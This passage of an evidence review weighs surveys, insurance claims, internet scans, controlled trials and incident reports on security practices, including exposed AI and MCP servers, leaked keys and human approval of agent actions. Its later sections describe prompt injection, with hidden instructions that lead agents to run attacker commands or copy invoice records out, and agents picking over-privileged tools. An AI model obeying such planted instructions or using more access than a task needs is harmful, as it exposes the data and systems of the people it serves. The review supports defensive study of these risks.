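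These numbers are invented, and the survey could also understate the benefit if the companies with the messiest systems are the first to buy a platform. More money, newer computers or more staff could also produce a gap. A more convincing study would use incident records instead of executives' estimates to track companies before and after they switched to a platform, and compare them with similar companies that didn't switch. Insurers can compare products better because they see customers both with and without losses.

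Executives who chose a platform also have a reason to say it was worth the money. Among executives with a mature approach to platforms, 98% agreed that their security processes were "efficient and clear", compared with 32% of those without one. Such near-unanimous agreement may partly reflect how executives feel about a decision they made.

The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the result. Palo Alto Networks sells security platforms, and IBM sells consulting and security services, partly through a partnership with Palo Alto Networks. In their announcement, the two companies say that effective security "requires platformization". IBM also sells identity, encryption and automation products of the kind that come out well in its breach studies, and it advertises its data security product, Guardium, in its commentary on the 2026 study.

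A seller's numbers can still be true, and IBM is quite frank about the limits of its breach studies, but its summary is worth checking against the details. IBM states in its commentary that 85% of breached organisations planned to spend more on security tools and governance in response to the most advanced AI models. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), 456 of the 602 organisations answered the follow-up survey in May 2026, and 356 of them knew about such models. ComplexDiscovery identifies the 85% as a share of these 356, so it represents about 300 organisations, or half of the original sample.

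Even if the platform results are accurate, they don't show that a company should buy everything from one supplier. A unified security platform can monitor models, clouds and email from several other companies, whereas in an integrated vendor stack the same supplier provides those too. The published results compare organisations with and without a platform, not those with one supplier and those with three or four. A company with 29 vendors might gain most of the benefit by cutting them to five. The average time to detect an incident is also a poor measure of rare but serious failures, such as an attacker taking over the supplier's account system, when the customer's monitoring might fail along with everything else.

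## What insurance claims and deployed systems show

Unlike IBM's breach studies, an insurer's records also cover companies that had no loss. The insurer knows how many policies it sold, so it can work out what share of the companies using a product made a claim. Claims also record actual losses, which are more reliable than executives' estimates. Technical measurement similarly reduces the need to rely on what companies say, because a researcher can find an AI server that accepts requests from anyone without asking its owner about the company's access policy.

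Insurance claims and internet scans both have gaps as evidence. Insurers have data only on companies that bought insurance, often after meeting the insurer's security requirements, so the most careless companies are probably missing. Customers who choose one product may also differ in other ways from those who choose another, so differences in their outcomes may not be due to the product. Good loss records are also scarce, and *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) describes the shortage as a barrier to checking whether insurers' pricing models work. Scans cover only systems exposed to the internet.

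Claims are also less independent than they look. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) used a language model to find claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause, such as the attack on the American health-payments company Change Healthcare. It linked more than 5,000 claims to just over 150 events, about 33 claims per event. An analyst who counted these as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident in their conclusions. Claims that share a cause are a real-world example of common-cause failure.

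Insurance records contain very little about AI systems. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) sorts claims into categories such as financial fraud, ransomware and data breach, with no category for AI systems, and discusses AI mainly as a tool for attackers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the AI insurance market as immature. For now, loss records can only show which general security practices are associated with fewer losses, so evidence on AI systems themselves has to come from scans and tests.

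### Which measures go with fewer losses

Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, looked for studies that could be used to rank security measures by how well they work. Each study had to use data from real systems facing real attackers, examine particular measures, and connect them to an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. They found 18 such studies, eleven from industry and seven from academics. The studies contained 128 variables, defined in many ways, so they grouped similar variables and looked for measures that repeatedly came near the top instead of averaging the results.

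Reducing the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could reach, came first. Companies do this by closing unused network ports, switching off risky services and configuring systems more strictly, a practice called hardening. Some of the attack surface comes with a company's size. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains each company ran explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

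Patching quickly came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with even one unfixed critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were about 3.7 times as likely.

The insurance broker Marsh compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. The table gives some of Marsh's results, as reported by Woods and Seymour. A figure of 5.58 means that if 1% of companies with the measure made a claim, 5.58% of those without it did. The last column is an interpretation and not part of Marsh's study.

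| Measure | Claims without it, relative to claims with it | Closest equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | Removing tools, connections and open servers that nobody needs |
| Control of privileged accounts | 2.92 | Limiting who can change an assistant's settings and permissions |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 | Watching what an agent does |
| Security training | 1.76 | Teaching staff what the assistant can reach |
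| Email filtering | 1.56 | Screening text before the assistant reads it |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | The same, for people who sign in |

Multi-factor authentication's low ranking is surprising, since a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it unevenly, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. In another study they reviewed, companies with multi-factor authentication paid 69% of ransoms and companies without it paid 81%. A second login step doesn't help restore locked files, so the companies that used it were probably better run in general. Marsh tested each measure separately, so differences in how well companies are run could affect every figure in the table, including the 5.58 for hardening.

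The ranking also favours what researchers can easily measure. A scan can detect an unpatched server from outside, but not whether anyone reads the logs. Most of the evidence came from companies with something to sell, but Woods and Seymour were somewhat reassured that it still favoured maintenance work an ordinary IT team can do by following public advice. They found little evidence for particular security products, and concluded that how a company implements a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure.

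Insurance claims provide some evidence for letting a large supplier run a company's systems. Coalition found that, among companies with revenue above $100 million, those running their own Microsoft Exchange mail server were 260% more likely to make a claim. A cloud provider patches the server for its customers, which would explain at least part of the difference. But a company that still runs its own old mail server may also be behind on other maintenance.

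### How far this carries over to AI

The review concerns general computer security, so applying it to AI systems needs justification. Reducing the attack surface carries over best because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. For example, an assistant with no tool for sending email can't forward invoices, even if a hidden instruction tricks it into trying.

The standard practice of patching applies to the ordinary software around a model, including its servers, code libraries and connectors. It applies less well to the model itself, because a newer model may follow more hidden instructions than the old one. A company should therefore install ordinary security fixes quickly but test a new model before deploying it.

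Multi-factor authentication checks people only when they sign in, so a thief who steals a connector's refresh token may never be asked for a second factor. Organisations also need to limit and revoke tokens.

### Google, Microsoft and email claims

The American cyber insurer At-Bay ranks email providers by its customers' claims. Its *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* covers more than 100,000 policy years (each is one company insured for one year) from 2021 to early 2025. Google Workspace customers made email claims 29% less often than average, and Microsoft 365 customers made them 13% more often. Microsoft's customers therefore made email claims about 1.6 times as often as Google's (1.13 ÷ 0.71).

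That gap had been much wider in At-Bay's previous ranking, *New InsurSec report ranks the top Email Services and Email Security Solutions*, where Google's customers had 54% fewer incidents than average and about a third as many as Microsoft's. Over the following year, claims tripled among Google's customers and rose by 65% among Microsoft's. If claims had grown at the same rates for another year, Google would have ranked behind Microsoft.

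At-Bay attributes Google's worse results to attackers' increasing use of well-written messages about invoices, which contain no malicious link or attachment for a filter to catch. Google's product is unlikely to have become three times worse in a year. The best defence against these messages is for someone in accounts to phone the supplier before changing its bank details, which depends more on the customer's procedures than on its email provider.

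Differences in customers' revenue and industry could explain much of the remaining gap. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) reports that companies with revenue of $100 million to $500 million made more than three times as many email claims as those under $25 million. Manufacturers made three times as many as the least targeted industry. At-Bay does not mention adjusting for revenue or industry in its summaries of the ranking.

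Suppose that small companies make one email claim a year per 100 companies and large ones make three, whichever provider they use. If 10% of Google's customers and 45% of Microsoft's were large, Google's customers would make 1.2 claims per 100 companies and Microsoft's 1.9, so size alone would explain the 1.6-fold gap. Size can't so easily explain the earlier threefold gap, because at these rates Google's customers would all have to be small and Microsoft's all large. The product, its default settings or some other difference between the customers probably contributed to that earlier gap.

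The summaries also omit how customers configured their email. Without that information, or a study of companies before and after they changed provider, the ranking is a weak reason to switch.

This is even weaker evidence about integrated stacks, since Google and Microsoft both sell one. At-Bay, which also sells email protection, advises customers to add a separate email security product rather than rely on their provider's built-in protection. But claims among customers who had such a product rose by 53% in 2024, and nearly every product did worse than the year before.

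### Ransomware and remote access

The pattern is clearer for ransomware, where At-Bay, in the 2026 report, attributes 87% of 2025 claims to attackers who entered through a remote-access service, up from 80% the year before. Most of these attackers came in through a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach the company's network from outside, and none of the ransomware claims began with an email.

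The 87% figure for remote access is probably a share of only the ransomware claims whose entry point At-Bay could identify. Devices from one manufacturer, SonicWall, were the entry point in 55% of the remote-access cases. If remote access accounted for 87% of all ransomware claims, SonicWall devices would account for about 48% of them, but At-Bay puts their share at one in three.

These figures show how attackers got in, not how risky each product was. To estimate that risk, the 2025 ranking compared customers who had a particular VPN with those who had none that At-Bay could detect. Customers with Cisco or Citrix VPNs were 6.8 times as likely to suffer ransomware, and those with other on-premises VPNs were 3.7 times as likely. Within a year, a criminal group called Akira had turned to SonicWall devices, and ransomware claims in the second half of 2025 rose by 53%. A company that had switched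 from Cisco to SonicWall because of the ranking would have been exposed to the new attacks, but it would have been safer from both waves if it had stopped exposing a VPN device to the internet. This again favours reducing the attack surface over picking the right brand.

At-Bay gives much of the credit for stopping ransomware to managed detection and response, a service in which people monitor a customer's systems around the clock and intervene. About 60% of Akira's victims already had leading software for detecting attacks on individual computers, so having the software wasn't enough to protect them. Two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or on a weekend, when a small company's IT staff are usually at home. Every victim that avoided full encryption of its files had round-the-clock monitoring.

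Like IBM's figure on access controls, this comparison is incomplete, because At-Bay doesn't say how many monitored companies had their files encrypted anyway. At-Bay also sells the monitoring service, and it advertises a "99.999% incident avoidance rate", or one failure in 100,000. It doesn't say what the rate measures, but this can hardly be a share of customers, because At-Bay insures only about 40,000 businesses.

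The case for monitoring is still plausible. Adam Tyra, At-Bay's security chief for customers, makes a less self-serving version of it in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. He thinks companies that can't yet pay for the service can get "almost the same level of protection" by setting their detection software to block attacks automatically and watching its alerts closely. Many have bought software that can do this but are nervous about letting it act alone. Making these changes takes configuration and staff time, whichever vendor they use.

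Insurers' commercial interests could bias their findings, but also give them a reason to be accurate. At-Bay earns money from security services, and Google's website hosts an earlier ranking in which At-Bay estimated that a typical company could save up to 50% on premiums by choosing the best product in a category, such as Google Workspace. But an insurer that misjudges which customers are safe has to pay for their losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because insurance can encourage criminals to attack. It argues that good pricing alone can't explain how small a share of their premiums the best insurers pay out. Some of these insurers may be choosing safer customers, though, which wouldn't make anyone more secure.

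### AI servers open to strangers

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, describes computers running Ollama, a free program for using AI models on one's own hardware. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 of these computers, in 130 countries, that anyone on the internet could reach. Ollama normally answers only the computer it runs on, so somebody had changed a setting on each one.

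Many of these computers probably don't belong to companies. More than half were on residential networks, and 36% appeared only once. A steadier group of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Nearly half of all the computers advertised that their models could use tools, but that doesn't prove anyone had connected any tools to them.

Counts of exposed AI servers depend heavily on the method. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) repeated a search that had found 1,139 open Ollama servers in September 2025 and found more than 25,000 in April 2026. Some of the increase probably came from improvements in the search engine. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) covered 15 programs for running models and counted 320,102 public services. These totals don't measure the share of companies that leave a server open, but they do show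 that many owners don't check what outsiders can reach.

A server that connects a model to a company's data is more worrying. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. For instance, a company can put an MCP server in front of its customer database so that agents can query it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected 28,715 possible servers from two search engines and sent each the protocol's opening message. Of these, 7,973 replied correctly, and when the researchers checked 100 of those by hand, they found one that had been wrongly identified as an MCP server.

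Of the servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of these, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave strangers access to more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The share of servers that leak something important is therefore probably much smaller than 40.55%. An inventory and a scan from outside the company's network would have caught the company's exposed server.

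Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, the standard method by which a user lets one program obtain an access token for another. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, so this result should be compared with the figure of about 70% from Zhou and colleagues, not with 40.55%. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run commands on a server with no access control, a clear failure of least privilege. Of 464 servers in one scan, 41.6% were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers launch servers without a security review, but the missing servers may have been test servers that were switched off.

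Servers that require a login can be insecure too. Zhou and colleagues tested the OAuth login process on 119 servers and found at least one flaw in every one. They had to leave out 316 servers with strict corporate access controls, so the sample probably leans towards weaker servers. Even so, the results suggest that few developers test their logins against attacks before launch.

These scans mostly find systems that people set up themselves, which somewhat supports buying a finished product with safe settings. They can't show that integrated stacks are safer, because outsiders can't scan the internal connections of Microsoft's or Google's services in the same way.

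### Keys that leak and keep working

Developers often paste passwords and access keys into their code and then publish the code by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new keys and passwords in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of code changes grew by 43%, so leaks per change fell by about 6%.

Keys for AI services are an exception. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked keys, found 1,275,105 for AI services, an increase of 81%. Part of the increase comes from better detection, since the company added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the previous year's count as a vendor's measurement rather than a census, and warns that finding a key doesn't establish that it still worked or that anyone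 misused it.

In its summary of the report, GitGuardian says it found 24,008 keys in configuration files for MCP and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. It partly blames popular setup guides, which tell developers to put keys directly into these files.

GitGuardian retested leaked keys that had worked when it found them in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026 because nobody had revoked them. Revoking a key takes little work if it has an owner who knows what will break.

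AI coding tools may add to the leaks, but the evidence is already dated. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of code changes made with Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 leaked a key, compared with 1.5% of all changes. That annual average, equal to 32 per 1,000, is inconsistent with GitGuardian's monthly figures, which peaked at 31 leaked keys per 1,000 changes in August. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working without the tool.

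AI applications can also leak keys while running. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined applications on public sites for sharing AI models, such as Hugging Face, and found 3,418 different leaked keys and tokens in 4,846 applications. Logs from 5,755 applications exposed users' prompts, while 138 applications logged credentials and 62 logged personal medical details. Guidance to log prompts should therefore also specify who can read the logs.

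### More access than the job needs

Researchers have few direct measurements of how much unnecessary access AI assistants have in real companies. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) collects figures for the accounts and automated jobs whose permissions agents often inherit. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Another study found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed.

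Agents may well use permissions that a person would have left unused. In tests covering 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than necessary in over 30% of cases, although a more limited tool would have worked. The tests weren't live deployments, but they suggest that companies can't rely on the model to apply least privilege.

The Claude connector and Copilot work within the employee's permissions, but *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) discusses an assistant that uses the company's own credentials. An employee with no access to a code repository could ask that assistant to fetch the code, and so could anyone who took over the employee's account. Before connecting an assistant, a company should find out whose permissions it uses.

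### Penetration tests of two agent products

Penetration tests are a form of red teaming in which specialists try to break into a product. They can find weaknesses deep inside it that no scan would reach. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes two tests that IBM researchers carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. One product helped developers fix bugs, and the other let customers build their own agents.

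In both cases, the testers got the product to run their commands on the servers that hosted it. From the first product's server, they could reach stored copies of code from other projects. On the second product's server, later sessions could find data left over from earlier ones. Both products' servers allowed connections to the outside world, which an attacker could use to send data out. Isolation and least privilege would have limited the damage even after the agent had been fooled.

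The developers had relied on safeguards that didn't suit agents. One team treated a user's request for help with a bug report as consent to everything the agent then did, although the report could contain instructions the user couldn't see. The existing security monitoring raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The products also didn't always log the agent's steps, which an investigator would need to explain why the agent misbehaved.

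Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and the testers had access to the first product's code, which sped up their work. But the weaknesses were in the hosting platform, which is the provider's responsibility under CoSAI's division of duties. A customer could have set every file permission correctly and still been exposed. Before buying such a product, a customer could ask the supplier for a summary of its latest penetration test and evidence that the faults have been fixed.

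## What controlled trials show about training, administration and human approval

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a security practice from other differences between companies more easily than surveys or insurance claims can. Chance decides who gets, for example, a training course, so if the groups are large, each should contain about the same mix of careful and careless people. Any clear difference afterwards is probably an effect of the training.

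Researchers have tested very few organisational security practices in controlled trials. Insurers and regulators often require practices such as annual training, but the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* notes that little public evidence supports many of them. The largest trials concern training against phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to get people to click a harmful link or give up a password.

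### Why ordinary comparisons mislead

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of a European holding company for a year. The company sent them fake phishing emails about once a month, and anyone who fell for one had to take a short course before going back to work. The share of emails that fooled someone dropped from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter, and the researchers credit the training.

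But the company trained everyone, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also varied greatly, with one fooling 36% of its recipients and two fooling nobody. Tóth and colleagues add that about 70% of people who fell for one email never fell for another, but this could have happened without any learning. Employees received about ten emails each and fell for 5.1% of them. If nobody learned anything and everyone had a 5.1% chance of falling for each email, about 78% of those who fell for at least one would have fallen for only one.

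The bias can also make training look harmful. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues studied 19,341 university employees who saw a training page whenever they clicked on a fake email. Of those who clicked, 20% clicked on the next one too, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. This comparison overstates the effect of training, because the training went to the people who were already most likely to click. Hydari and colleagues estimate that the click and the training page together raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and that lasting differences between people explain most of the rest of the gap.

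### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a much stronger test. In 2023, UC San Diego Health ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months, covering 19,789 employees. Each employee received one fake email a month.

The organisation randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. Anyone who clicked the link in a fake email landed on a web page that differed by group. The control group saw an ordinary error message. Two groups saw general advice about phishing, one as a page to read and the other as questions to answer. The last two groups saw advice in the same two formats, adapted to the email they had just fallen for.

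The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Averaged over the ten emails, the rates were about 12.0% and 13.8%. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, a small effect that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the end of the trial, 56% of the employees had clicked on a phishing link at least once.

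Most employees barely looked at the training. Depending on the group, they closed between 37% and 51% of the training pages immediately, though script-blocking software may have produced some of these readings. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. They don't seem to have grown tired of the training, because they completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

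In the interactive groups, employees who had completed a session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who had not. In the groups that only had a page to read, each additional completed session was associated with an 18.5% higher likelihood of failing. Completion was not randomised, so neither figure shows that the training caused the difference. Ho and colleagues suspect that the interactive training did teach something, because finishing a page of text was not linked to a similar advantage. However, people who work through a quiz may already be more careful than people who scroll to the bottom of a page and click a button.

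The organisation also required a yearly security course. Employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who were overdue, though this comparison wasn't randomised either.

The trial trained only people who clicked, typically about 10% of recipients in a campaign, so it could have missed the benefit of training everyone. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, tested training that didn't depend on clicking at an American financial technology firm with 12,511 employees. The firm randomly assigned them to no training, a lecture-style course, or the course plus interactive exercises, then sent them fake phishing emails. Neither kind of training made a statistically significant difference to how often people clicked or reported an email. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. The evidence comes from one vendor's training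 at one firm, which is too narrow to support the paper's title, but a large benefit from such training seems unlikely.

### A smaller trial in Norway

A trial at a large Norwegian hospital, published in 2026, was too small to settle much. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues tested a message rather than a training course. They sent about 830 staff one of two questionnaires, chosen at random. One version included the message, which was meant to make people notice when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs about security. The hospital then sent everyone a fake phishing email.

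Few staff filled in the questionnaire. Of those with usable results, 14 of the 32 who saw the message clicked (44%), compared with 22 of the 34 who didn't see it (65%). The main test, which also included 753 staff who hadn't answered, found no significant difference. Going by the 66 people alone, the message's effect could be anywhere from a 45 percentage point cut in clicking to a three-point increase. A trial using a single email would need about 6,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as the one in San Diego.

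Practice may work better than advice. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* compared skills-based training with conventional awareness training among 72 MITRE employees, and reports an improvement over 12 months. It also checked whether people had just started reporting harmless messages. But the participants had volunteered for a training study, so they may have been more willing to train than most employees. Most of the hospital employees in San Diego left the training page within a minute.

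### Training people to use AI

None of these trials tested training in the safe use of AI, but they suggest that a company shouldn't count a yearly AI course as one of its main safeguards, or treat completion records as evidence that the course worked. Some employee will eventually miss a strange request, so an assistant's safety shouldn't depend on every employee spotting them.

Staff may still need training on AI. Phishing courses try to improve a quick judgement about a deceptive message, whereas much AI training passes on facts that people couldn't guess, such as which tools the company has approved or that an assistant can open every file its user can. The trials also didn't test teaching engineers how attackers target models, which most of the engineers Mink and colleagues interviewed had never had to learn.

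A company can run its own trial fairly cheaply. If it can't train everyone at once, it could randomly choose half its teams to train first, then compare how much unapproved AI use shows up in each half's network traffic before training the rest.

### An AI agent for administrators

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), Bono, Cheng and Lozano, who all worked for Microsoft, tested one of the benefits the company claims for its own products. The agent is part of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and suggests changes to conditional access policies, the rules that decide when people may sign in and what they must prove first.

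The trial recruited 162 freelance administrators through Upwork, most with more than three years' experience. It randomly assigned 79 to have access to the agent's suggestions and 83 to work without them, but both groups could search the web and use other AI tools. Everyone did the same four tasks in a simulated small organisation and earned more for speed and accuracy.

| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with it | Time saved at equal accuracy |
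|---|---|---|---|
| Find two similar policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Find which recommended policies are missing | 0.15 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Plan the gradual introduction of a policy | 0.72 | 0.85 | 37% |
| Add new users to the right policy | 0.49 | 0.76 | 45% |
| All four (maximum 4) | 1.80 | 2.66 | 43% |

Total accuracy rose by 48%. The time savings are between people with the same accuracy, because administrators without the agent might otherwise look fast by giving up early. The agent helped most with finding missing policies, where an oversight can leave a way in for attackers. But administrators with the agent still averaged only 0.46 out of 1 on that task, so a company couldn't safely treat the result as a complete check.

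Bono and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation leaves out the frictions of a real workplace, that freelancers may differ from in-house staff, and that they didn't measure long-term learning or overreliance on the agent. Smaller problems are that a language model marked the rollout plans and that the paper gives two different marking schemes for them. The group with the agent also had somewhat more experienced people, although adjusting for this mattered for only one task.

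This is good evidence despite the authors' employer, and the most direct so far for an integrated vendor stack. A supplier that runs the identity service can build an assistant that reads its settings, and administrators who use the assistant make fewer of the mistakes that Birman and Schneider expected standardisation to reduce. The trial didn't compare Microsoft's agent with another company's agent connected to Entra, so a system assembled from different vendors' products might do as well. It also didn't measure breaches or what administrators do when the agent's suggestion is wrong.

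### Approval fatigue and permissions that only widen

Many companies rely on a person to approve an AI agent's actions and catch its mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the weakness of this as approval fatigue, where people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions as they came up, and 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open. A single coding task can produce dozens of requests, so users click "always allow" or approve everything for the session. Each choice expands the agent's permissions, and only two of the 21 systems offered any way to reduce them again. Permissions can therefore build up within an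 afternoon, much as an employee's do over a longer period.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when a reviewer's attention runs out. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests, and then becomes less reliable with each further request ℓ:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is catching 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th request and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 example actions that an automatic filter had scored for risk. When the filter sent everything to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, because the reviewer was still alert for more of the dangerous actions.

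Neither work is a trial. Wang and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't study users. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the result follows from that assumption. Turan's model explains how more oversight could make a system less safe, but only experiments can show how many requests a person can handle.

### What people approve in experiments

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment, along with usage data. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with its agent and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

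Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in this result, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. The comparison also doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Still, the gap is far too large for these problems to explain easily.

In the published counts, the automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. Two safeguards were again less effective together than their separate failure rates would suggest, even though one of them was human.

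In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

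*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. The reports don't cover the times automatic approval caused no problems, so they can't show how risky it is.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether standing rules work better than repeated requests for approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action still let 40% of the excessive ones through.

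Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They did worse, letting 60% of the excessive actions go ahead. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. They felt no less in control than the others. Yan later added people to this group without random assignment, but the result was similar among the original randomised participants. Some of the excessive actions were also mild (nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport), and no one's money or messages were at stake.

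A better approval screen may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. An ordinary approval request looks fine because the recipient and the tool are both allowed.

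Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's steps cut this to 32.5%, and also adding a summary of what the action would do cut it to 24.2%. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be chance, but the overall drop is substantial. With the added information, people also refused slightly more legitimate requests and took about 33 seconds per decision instead of 16. At that rate, reviewing 200 requests a day would take nearly two hours.

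People did much better in this experiment than in Anthropic's, probably in part because half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and people at work may see a dangerous request only once in several months. Hossain and colleagues' screen might therefore perform much worse in an office.

Companies should reserve human approval for the few actions that are hard to undo, and the approval screen should show what each action will do. Permissions given for one task should expire when that task ends. Automatic checks can handle routine requests, but tests commissioned by Anthropic show that determined attackers can still defeat some vendors' prompt-injection filters. In those tests, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode.

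The same evidence applies to the Claude connector's new "needs approval" setting. An administrator who leaves the mail-sending tool on that setting is relying on each employee to notice the one bad email among hundreds of good ones. Blocking the tool for employees who don't need it is safer.

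## Incident reports: failures in how organisations ran and connected AI systems

A real breach usually gets past several safeguards, and an incident report lets readers follow it through each one. Investigators can identify the decision that made the breach possible, the alert that nobody acted on and the setting that limited the damage, but they can't work out how common any of these are, because nobody counts the companies that made the same decision and weren't harmed.

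Published reports also leave out most near misses, because companies often have to tell customers whose data was lost but can keep quiet about attacks they stopped. One exception is METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, which disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security anyway. With so few accounts like this, published reports contain far more evidence about safeguards that failed than about those that worked.

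Most incident reports are written by the company that had the incident. That company knows more than anyone else about what happened, but it also has the most reason to stress the attacker's skill and the speed of its own response.

### Vercel and one employee's AI tool

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had read some of the environment variables its customers store with it (Vercel, 2026). These are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and access keys.

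The attack began at another company, Context.ai, which makes a small AI tool. According to Trend Micro, password-stealing malware infected Context.ai in about February. A Vercel employee used the tool and had connected it to a work Google account. Vercel doesn't say in its bulletin which permissions the employee had granted, or whether anyone at Vercel had approved the tool, so this may or may not have been shadow AI. Either way, the missing practice was control over connected apps. Requiring an administrator to approve each outside app gives someone a chance to ask why a small supplier needs so much access to an employee's account.

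The attacker used Context.ai's access to take over the employee's Google account, then used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and the customers' variables. Least privilege should have stopped the attack at one of these steps. An employee may well need a powerful account, but effective access controls should prevent an attacker from using an AI tool's connection to reach customers' passwords.

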